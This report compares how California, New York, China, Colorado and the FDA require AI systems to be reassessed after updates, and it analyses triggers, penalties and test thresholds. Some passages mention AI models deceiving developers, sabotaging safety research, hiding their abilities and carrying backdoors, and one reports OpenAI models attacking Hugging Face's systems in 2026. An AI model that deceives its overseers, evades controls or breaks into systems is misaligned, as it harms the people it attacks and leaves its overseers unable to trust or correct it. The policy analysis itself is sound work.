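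It is debatable whether the company's method settles the question. The better argument is that it does not, since a large company could otherwise adopt a method under which no update ever qualified. Subdivision (c), which contains the duty to publish a report, also applies to every frontier developer, including smaller ones that need no framework and so have no published method. The phrase must have some meaning of its own for them. The legislature's decision to prescribe no standards supports the opposing view, that the Attorney General can complain only when a company fails to follow its own method. Either way, a court would probably respect any reasonable method that a company had published in advance.

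California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers.

It is also unclear whether the phrase covers changes that leave the model's weights alone, such as a new system prompt, a weaker filter or an added tool. Subdivision (c) refers to a version of "an existing frontier model", and the statute's rule for counting computation gives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the weights, as examples of modifications. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that a change outside the weights does not create a modified version of the model. The EU's Code expressly mentions additional tools, but in California a company must reassess its model after adding a tool only if its own framework provides for that.

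CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains that SB 53 does not exclude models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. But the duty to report falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. If a customer downloads a model, fine-tunes it and offers the result to the public, the customer deploys it. The customer is probably not a frontier developer, since that term seems to require a company to have used the threshold amount of computation itself, so nobody would owe a report. Whether anyone owes a report is less certain when the customer fine-tunes through the developer's API, because the developer then runs the modified copy on its own machines and makes it available.

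By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not cover "substantially modified", but the legislature could still add a definition of that term on its own initiative.

### What the companies have promised

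SB 53 lets companies define what triggers new tests, so what California can enforce depends largely on the wording of their frameworks. The published promises of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ mainly in how much the company has to judge before a test is required.

| Company and date of wording | When it reassesses or reports | What the Attorney General would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | It reassesses when something has materially undermined the case for a model's safety | The update materially undermined that case |
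| OpenAI, May 2026 | It "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations | No breach is possible, because OpenAI has promised nothing definite |
| Google, April 2026 | It reassesses when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that this could materially undermine the case for safety | The version had improved that much, and Google believed it could undermine the case |
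| Anthropic, 2026 | It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a system card with each new model family | More than six months passed without a report, or a new family came out without a card |

Anthropic's calendar would be the easiest of these to enforce, because checking it only requires counting months. It also covers gradual change, since a report falls due even if no single update was important. But a company can meet a deadline for a report without repeating its adversarial tests, unless it has also promised what the report will contain. Google's condition is the hardest to enforce because it depends on what the company itself believes, and the evidence for that would be in internal messages and minutes. OpenAI's exception for a model with no material change in capabilities could cover a weakened safety filter, because weakening the filter does not change what the model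 can do.

Under SB 53, a company's promise is enforceable only if it is part of the company's "frontier AI framework", which the statute defines as the company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Companies often have several safety documents, so it can be unclear which promises count. Anthropic's calendar for risk reports, for example, is binding in California only if it is included in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework or a court treats the company's documents as one set of protocols. Google would face the same question about its Frontier Safety Framework if it relied on a different document in California. There is less doubt about OpenAI's promises because they are in a joint framework for California and the EU.

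SB 53 binds companies whether or not they signed the EU's Code. Meta and xAI must each publish and follow a framework if they have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and exceed the revenue threshold. If Meta's framework promises retesting, that promise could be enforceable in California even though Meta has accepted none of the Code's triggers.

### How a promise to retest becomes enforceable

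Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its safety policy faced mainly criticism. Lawfare describes SB 53 as formalising practices that a few developers, such as Anthropic, already followed. Suppose a large developer's framework promises to repeat its hacking tests whenever further training raises the model's score on a named coding benchmark by five points. The promise acquires legal force in this way:

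1. The company publishes the framework, as subdivision (a) requires. The same subdivision obliges the company to "write, implement, comply with" it.
2. The company trains its model further, and the score rises from 70 to 76. The condition in the framework has come true, so the hacking tests are due.
3. The company deploys the new version without running them. Under section 22757.15, failing to comply with its own framework is a violation, even if nobody comes to harm.
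4. The company's transparency report claims that it followed its framework. Unless the company made that statement in good faith and it was reasonable, this is a second violation.
5. The Attorney General, who alone can sue, brings a civil action. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one.

If the framework had promised to repeat the tests "as appropriate", the case would probably have failed at the second step. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a specific promise than a vague one. One developer received a zero for evaluation frequency because of this kind of vague promise, which would also protect it from a lawsuit under SB 53.

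The fine is small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for one violation, while the EU's 3% limit would come to $300 million. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so five untested updates might count as five violations or as one continuing violation. Publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may worry a large company more than the penalty.

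The state also has to learn that a developer skipped a test before it can act. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what companies claim, though they add that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The first assessment seems more accurate for repeat tests, because the state receives confidential summaries about internal use and reports of incidents, but no log of updates and no routine access to the models.

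Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence that a test was skipped, because the staff who run the tests would know. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, and they can go directly to the Attorney General. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed contractors from this protection. Their removal is a loss for adversarial testing because companies often hire outside red teamers.

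### Rewriting the framework

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise in its framework can change the framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard for the justification. "Our testers found that these evaluations no longer predict real attacks" and "the tests delayed our releases" would both seem to satisfy the statute, provided they were true.

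The 30 days allowed for publishing a changed framework leave it unclear which version binds the company in the meantime. Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to stop retesting after further training, releases an untested update on 8 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. On the day of the release, the framework on its website still promises a test. The company could argue that the framework consists of its documented protocols, which it had already changed, and that the 30-day allowance would have no purpose if changes took effect only on publication. The Attorney General could answer that the company must comply with the framework it publishes, and that leaving the old promise online was a misleading statement about its compliance. The Attorney General's position fits a transparency law better, but the text doesn't settle the question. A cautious company would publish the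 new framework before releasing the update.

There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. Test methods change quickly, and a company should not have to repeat an evaluation that is no longer informative. Companies would also be reluctant to make promises they could never withdraw. SB 53 therefore lets a company withdraw a promise openly but not break it secretly. How much protection this gives depends on whether journalists, customers and legislators read companies' justifications for the changes and object.

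### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model combined the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. SB 53 requires the same report for a new model as for a substantially modified one, so which of the two GPT-5.3-Codex is has no legal effect.

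The dispute concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it used to classify risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with a "high" risk rating before safeguards are in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

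The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to do what its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework requires safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards before the release.

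OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had included a clarification in the model's safety report. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

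OpenAI's critics disagreed. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

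SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in a different one might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing the violation. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the revised framework with a justification. No such duty arose if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant.

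The complaint was about safeguards. OpenAI had tested the model, and nobody accused it of skipping a repeat test. But a promise to retest could fail because of similar ambiguity. If a framework required new tests after a change in "capability and autonomy", a company could read this as requiring a change in both, while its critics read it as requiring a change in either.

California has taken no publicly known enforcement action over the release. In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Attorney General Rob Bonta had said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reported remark was not an announcement that either company had violated SB 53.

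### Incidents during development

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July 2026, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at another company's computers need not cause any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

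In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate new models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI by raising its smaller competitors' costs.

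The proposal would cover the weeks in which a company trains and tests an update, when SB 53 otherwise has little effect, but it would not create a duty to retest. Even if monitoring revealed that a model had broken into another company's systems during training, the developer could still release the model without repeating any assessment its framework didn't require.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which bring the Act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The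 law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some provisions still differ markedly from California's.

The amended RAISE Act did not make the trigger more specific. Section 1421, titled *Transparency requirements* on the New York State Senate's website, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Like California's law, the Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and does not define "substantially modified." As in California, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to meet that description.

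New York's introductory wording is stricter, however, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A framework stating only that the company "considers the significance of each update" might satisfy California's law but would be hard to call detailed. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework to the stricter standard, and California could then enforce any extra detail too.

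New York's greater advantage is that a regulator can add to the rules. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations to implement the Act. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use these powers to explain when a model is substantially modified, or to require a short public notice of smaller updates. Its power to order companies to repeat adversarial tests is less certain, because its express powers concern information and the Act requires no particular test.

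| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a changed model | At or before deployment of a substantially modified version | The same |
| The framework's treatment of each subject | How the company "approaches" it | "In detail", how the company "handles" it |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use | Three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Three months, or a reasonable schedule that the office has agreed to |
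| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, then $3 million for each later one |
| Power to make rules on transparency reports | None | Held by the new office |

The higher penalty for repeated violations could matter to a company that updates its model often. If a court counted five untested updates as five violations, the maximum penalty would be $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. According to CCIA, New York's original bill would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats.

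Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so retraining a model does not trigger an early renewal.

The December agreement included a provision on models modified by outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memorandum, under which a developer reporting an incident with such a model could describe the limits of its own knowledge. This implied that the original developer might have to report incidents involving a customer's fine-tuned copy. The reporting section of the amending bill omits this provision. It requires reports of incidents "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models, which could include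 modified copies, and a separate clause lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Neither the reporting section nor that clause requires anyone to test a modified copy.

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The new office has opened registration, and large developers must register by the day the Act takes effect.

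### Federal opposition and the state laws

As of early December 2026, federal action has displaced neither law. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at such state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Displacing one would normally take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

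None of these has removed the state laws so far. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier AI laws in place: California, New York and Illinois. On 24 October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still gave the section's effective date as 1 January 2027. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that federal policymakers were still working through similar questions.

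Both statutes allow developers to follow federal rules in place of state ones, but only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting requirements. A developer can then meet those requirements by declaring that it intends to follow the designated document and doing so. It would still have to publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model and follow its own framework.

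## China and Colorado: general AI rules that name updates as a trigger

China's standard for public generative AI services and Colorado's 2024 AI Act both name an important change as a reason to assess the AI again, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers decide which updates matter. The Chinese assessment is a fixed test with pass marks. Colorado's Act, which the state repealed before it took effect, called for a written analysis of discrimination risks.

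### Assessment and filing in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document set a clear standard for the assessment.

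Under TC260-003, a company prepares to launch a service in three steps:

1. It checks its training data, its model and its safety measures against every provision of the document. For each one it records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons.
2. It writes a report with an overall conclusion. The company may do this work itself or hire a third party. If it does the work itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part.
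3. It submits the report when it files the service with the regulator.

A company that does not meet a provision can show that another measure works equally well, or explain how it plans to comply. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that is on file.

### The clause on important updates

TC260-003 also requires a "management mechanism" for repeating in-house safety assessments after important model updates and upgrades. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology…*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps this clause almost word for word.

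Neither text defines "important" or gives an example. Retraining a flagship model almost certainly counts, but a company could dispute whether almost any smaller change does. The clause also refers to updates of the model, so it may not cover a new system prompt or a weaker output filter. Under the EU's definition of a substantial modification, a provider at least knows to look at compliance and intended purpose.

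TC260-003 lets a company have a third party carry out an in-house assessment, so "in-house" seems to mean that the company arranges the work. Because the 2025 standard dropped the chapter with the rules on assessors and signatures, a company could give the repeat assessment to the team that built the update.

The clause literally requires a procedure for repeat assessments, which a company could have but never use. Under Appendix B of the 2025 standard, the assessor therefore looks for a safety assessment record after each important update, and the service does not comply on this point if one is missing. But the clause sets no deadline, and "after" could mean after the public has started using the new version. The company must keep the record but does not have to send it to the regulator, and neither text specifies when an update requires a new filing.

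The 2025 standard's section on training suggests a broader trigger, giving re-testing after any optimisation, update or upgrade as an example of a measure that a company "may" adopt.

### The test in numbers

The table gives the minimum figures in the 2025 standard.

| What the test measures | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
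| Refusal of harmful questions | 500 questions | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Refusal of legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The company must update its question banks at least once a month and cover every language and medium that the service supports. The limit on refusing legitimate questions is sensible, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. The legitimate questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

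The 90% pass mark is an average over very different risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14, which makes 1,130, and the company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. One of the 14 is content that endangers someone's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 has only 20 questions on it, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them:

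$$1{,}000 \times \frac{20}{2{,}000} = 10$$

An updated model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and lose only one percentage point.

The pass mark also doesn't depend on how the previous version performed. If the old version gave 20 risky answers in 1,000 and the new one gives 90, the new version passes even though failures have more than quadrupled. A company could detect the increase by asking both versions the same questions, as *RADE* recommends. The monthly refresh of the question bank makes that harder unless the company keeps part of the bank unchanged.

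This is adversarial testing only in a limited sense. Some questions try to draw out illegal content, but the standard does not require testers to change their approach when the model refuses or to try jailbreaks. Most of the test checks content. Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

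TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to create biological weapons, but it included no test for these dangers. The 2025 standard omits this passage but requires companies to monitor user input for injection and other adversarial attacks. Companies must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), whether or not they have updated it.

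The test covers the model's raw output, before any other program has processed it. A company that loosened its output filter would therefore get the same score, even if users saw more harmful answers.

### Legal force and practice

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, and a standards vendor's page for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as one. Only the 90% pass mark is in the standard's main text; the question banks, samples and refusal rates are in Appendix B, which is "for reference". By contrast, the main chapters of TC260-003 made the sample sizes and all the pass marks compulsory for a company that followed it.

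A company that wants to file its service still has good reason to use the standard's test before launch, because the regulator expects it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures is binding, and the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, according to its introduction. The company is under less pressure after filing, since the results of a repeat assessment stay in its own records.

CSET, which translated the standard *Cybersecurity Technology*, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. There is little public evidence of repeat assessments, and the standard doesn't require companies to publish them. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, but it doesn't make clear how many of the company's ten releases under one model name would be important enough to assess.

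### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment, themselves or through a contractor, at least once a year and also within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available.

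The act defined this as a deliberate change that results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, sex or another protected characteristic. The trigger was therefore narrower than the EU's. A deployer whose hiring tool became easier to fool with hidden text in a CV after an update would have owed a new assessment only if the update also created a new reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

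An impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any data the deployer had used to customise it, and the monitoring and safeguards after deployment. It also had to analyse the risk of discrimination and explain what the deployer had done about it. After a modification, the deployer also had to disclose how far its use had matched the developer's intentions.

None of this required a new test, adversarial or otherwise. The deployer had to list any metrics it used to evaluate performance, but it only had to include information it reasonably knew or could obtain. A retailer could have assessed a modified hiring tool by reading the vendor's documents. If the vendor had supplied a new version on 1 March, the assessment would have been due by 30 May, and the retailer could have used the tool to rank applicants for those three months.

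For systems that continue to learn after release, the act excluded changes that resulted from the learning, but only if the deployer or its contractor had predetermined them when completing the initial impact assessment and the system's technical documentation included them. The EU has a similar exemption, but there the provider plans the change. Under Colorado's version, a retailer would have needed the vendor's help to predict what the tool might learn. The yearly assessment still applied to these systems, even when all their changes were excluded.

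### A fixed test and a written assessment

China's test produces figures that a second team can check, but it can find only the faults its questions cover. Colorado's assessment could have addressed dangers that nobody foresaw when writing a question bank, although its quality would have depended on how thoroughly the deployer looked.

Suppose an update makes a hiring tool favour applicants from one neighbourhood. China's test includes questions on regional discrimination, but it could miss this bias because each answer could look harmless by itself and the pattern appears only across hundreds of rankings. A Colorado deployer would have had to analyse the risk of discrimination in its own hiring. It could have found the bias by comparing shortlists from before and after the update, or missed it by relying on the vendor's assurances.

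The Chinese refusal test might well detect an update that weakened a chatbot's refusals, but Colorado's act did not address harmful answers unless they affected one of the decisions it covered.

Colorado's yearly deadline had the advantage of applying even if nobody noticed a change or called it substantial. The Chinese standard requires regular monitoring and monthly updates to the questions, but it sets no deadline for repeating the whole assessment.

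### Repeal before the first assessment

The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) warned of the effect of Colorado's act on businesses and reported that Governor Jared Polis had echoed these concerns in a letter, although he signed the bill. The state later postponed the start of the act's duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phillip Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer.

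Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will not take effect and that the new law eliminates impact assessments, risk management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, which it says are reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's delay of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee of legislators then recommended the new approach. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says critics expected the old duties to stifle innovation. These objections concern the burden of the whole act and don't show that reassessing a modified system was a bad idea.

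The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the repeat assessment with a notice. A developer of automated decision-making technology must tell each deployer about any "material update" within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to affect the system's intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. The definition expressly includes changes to model parameters, default settings and associated software, and it excludes routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect. This definition is much clearer than China's "important" or California's "substantially modified", but a material update triggers only the notice and some record-keeping.

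The new law keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Such a change, too, requires only a notice.

The notice would help the retailer with the hiring tool, because the vendor could not replace the language model without telling the retailer. The retailer could then test the new version, though this law would not require it to. The vendor itself might still not be told when its supplier changes the model. Developers owe the notice to deployers, so the company that supplies the language model does not clearly owe one to a vendor that builds a product on it.

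Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and update notices for at least three years. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer which version of the tool it used, and the answer could help link several complaints to one update. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, but if the Attorney General thinks a violation can be corrected, the company will usually have 60 days to do so first.

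The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The implementing rules were in draft at the end of October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

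Companies may still have a reason to test after an update because Colorado's anti-discrimination laws continue to apply. If a modified hiring tool discriminates unlawfully, a court can divide liability between the vendor and the retailer according to their relative fault, and failing to test the new version could count against either of them.

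## Medical devices: changes approved in advance and monitoring after sale

Under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, a developer can release an updated model without a regulator's permission. By contrast, a medical device maker in the United States needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a device with a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, companies have been able to get that decision in advance by describing the change and the tests the changed device must pass.

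### When a change needs a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If there is no predicate, the company can ask the FDA to classify the device as a new type through the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which needs a supplement to that approval for any change affecting safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

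The word "could" settles a question that the EU AI Act leaves open. An improvement can affect effectiveness as much as a fault can, and the FDA treats retraining a model to make it more accurate as a change that would generally need a new submission. The company first decides whether a change needs one, and in October 2017 the FDA published guidance on making that decision, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described an earlier draft, in which the FDA considered a new 510(k) likely if a change could create or alter a hazardous situation, require a new risk control or affect how the device works clinically. Updates that only strengthened cybersecurity or restored the device to its last cleared specifications would usually not need one. Under that approach, a company could quickly reverse a bad update, as OpenAI did with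 GPT-4o.

In its clearance letters, the FDA reminds companies that they must review, approve and document changes to a device's design, even those too small to need a submission. The EU's Code of Practice requires no such record. The FDA's new quality rules, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026, and the agency considers them substantially similar to the old ones.

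### The predetermined change control plan

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a company change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared. Requiring a submission for every retraining would be slow for software that improves with data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces this approach to a framework that the FDA proposed in 2019. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get an unsafe or ineffective device authorised by promising to fix it later.

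The FDA issued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. Both versions divide a plan into three parts, which the 2024 version describes in detail.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. The FDA recommends including only a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The description should also state how often the company expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

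The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

1. Data management covers how the company will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers who train the model.
2. Re-training covers which parts of the model may change and what prompts a new round, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift in the data.
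3. Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
4. Update procedures cover how the company will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original, and considers the combined effect of all the changes and how each one affects the others.

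The FDA expects test protocols to compare a changed device with both the original and the most recent version, which guards against small losses that accumulate. The Code's "similarly safe or safer" route has no express safeguard of this kind. Suppose a device's plan allows sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the device detects, to fall by at most two percentage points, and each update lowers it by one. The third update would pass when compared with the second but fail when compared with the original. Section 515C also bars companies from using a version changed under a plan as a predicate, at least until the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

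The FDA's guidance includes invented examples that show where a plan's protection ends.

| Device and planned change | What the company then does | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient monitor, which the company will retrain to give fewer false alarms | False alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | No |
| The same monitor | The company wants to claim that the model now predicts a crisis before it begins | Yes |
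| Skin-lesion software, which the company will extend to phones with good enough cameras | It adds two phones that meet the specification | No |
| The same software | It adds a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Ventilator software, which the company will retrain for one group of patients | It retrains as planned but checks the results against a different reference standard | Yes |

The ventilator example is the strictest of these. The company made the change it had described, and the new model may have been better, but the company had not tested it as agreed. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool largely judges for itself whether its testing matched its plan.

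### A mammography model retrained for a new machine

MammoScreen, made by the French company Therapixel, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores them from one to ten. The radiologist makes the decision. The FDA (2025) cleared version 4 on 3 July 2025 together with a plan for two later changes. One adds support for GE mammography machines without retraining the model. The other retrains the model for a manufacturer other than GE and Hologic, whose machines provide the benchmark.

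The plan measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen cancer case higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Therapixel calculates the AUC for the whole examination, for each breast and for each finding, where the software must also mark the right place.

Depending on the design of the comparison, the plan limits either the loss of AUC relative to Hologic images or the AUC itself. Both limits apply to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the test. These are some of the limits for whole examinations:

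| Type of images | AUC on Hologic images | Lowest acceptable end of the interval for the difference | Lowest acceptable end of the interval for the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 2D images | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| 3D and standard 2D images, with earlier 2D images | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| 3D and synthetic 2D images, with earlier images of both kinds | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.84 |

The looser limit of −0.05 probably reflects a less certain benchmark, since the interval around that AUC of 0.89 runs from 0.84 to 0.93.

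Suppose Therapixel retrains the model for a new manufacturer's 2D images and the AUC is 0.885, a loss of 0.005. If the standard error of the difference, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, is 0.006, the lower end of the interval is:

$$-0.005 - 1.96 \times 0.006 \approx -0.017$$

This is above −0.02, so the model passes at this level. With fewer test cases, the standard error might be 0.012. The lower end would then be about −0.029, and the model would fail even with the same measured loss. The rule therefore penalises a company for testing too little, whereas the Code's "similarly safe or safer" comparison can reward it for doing so.

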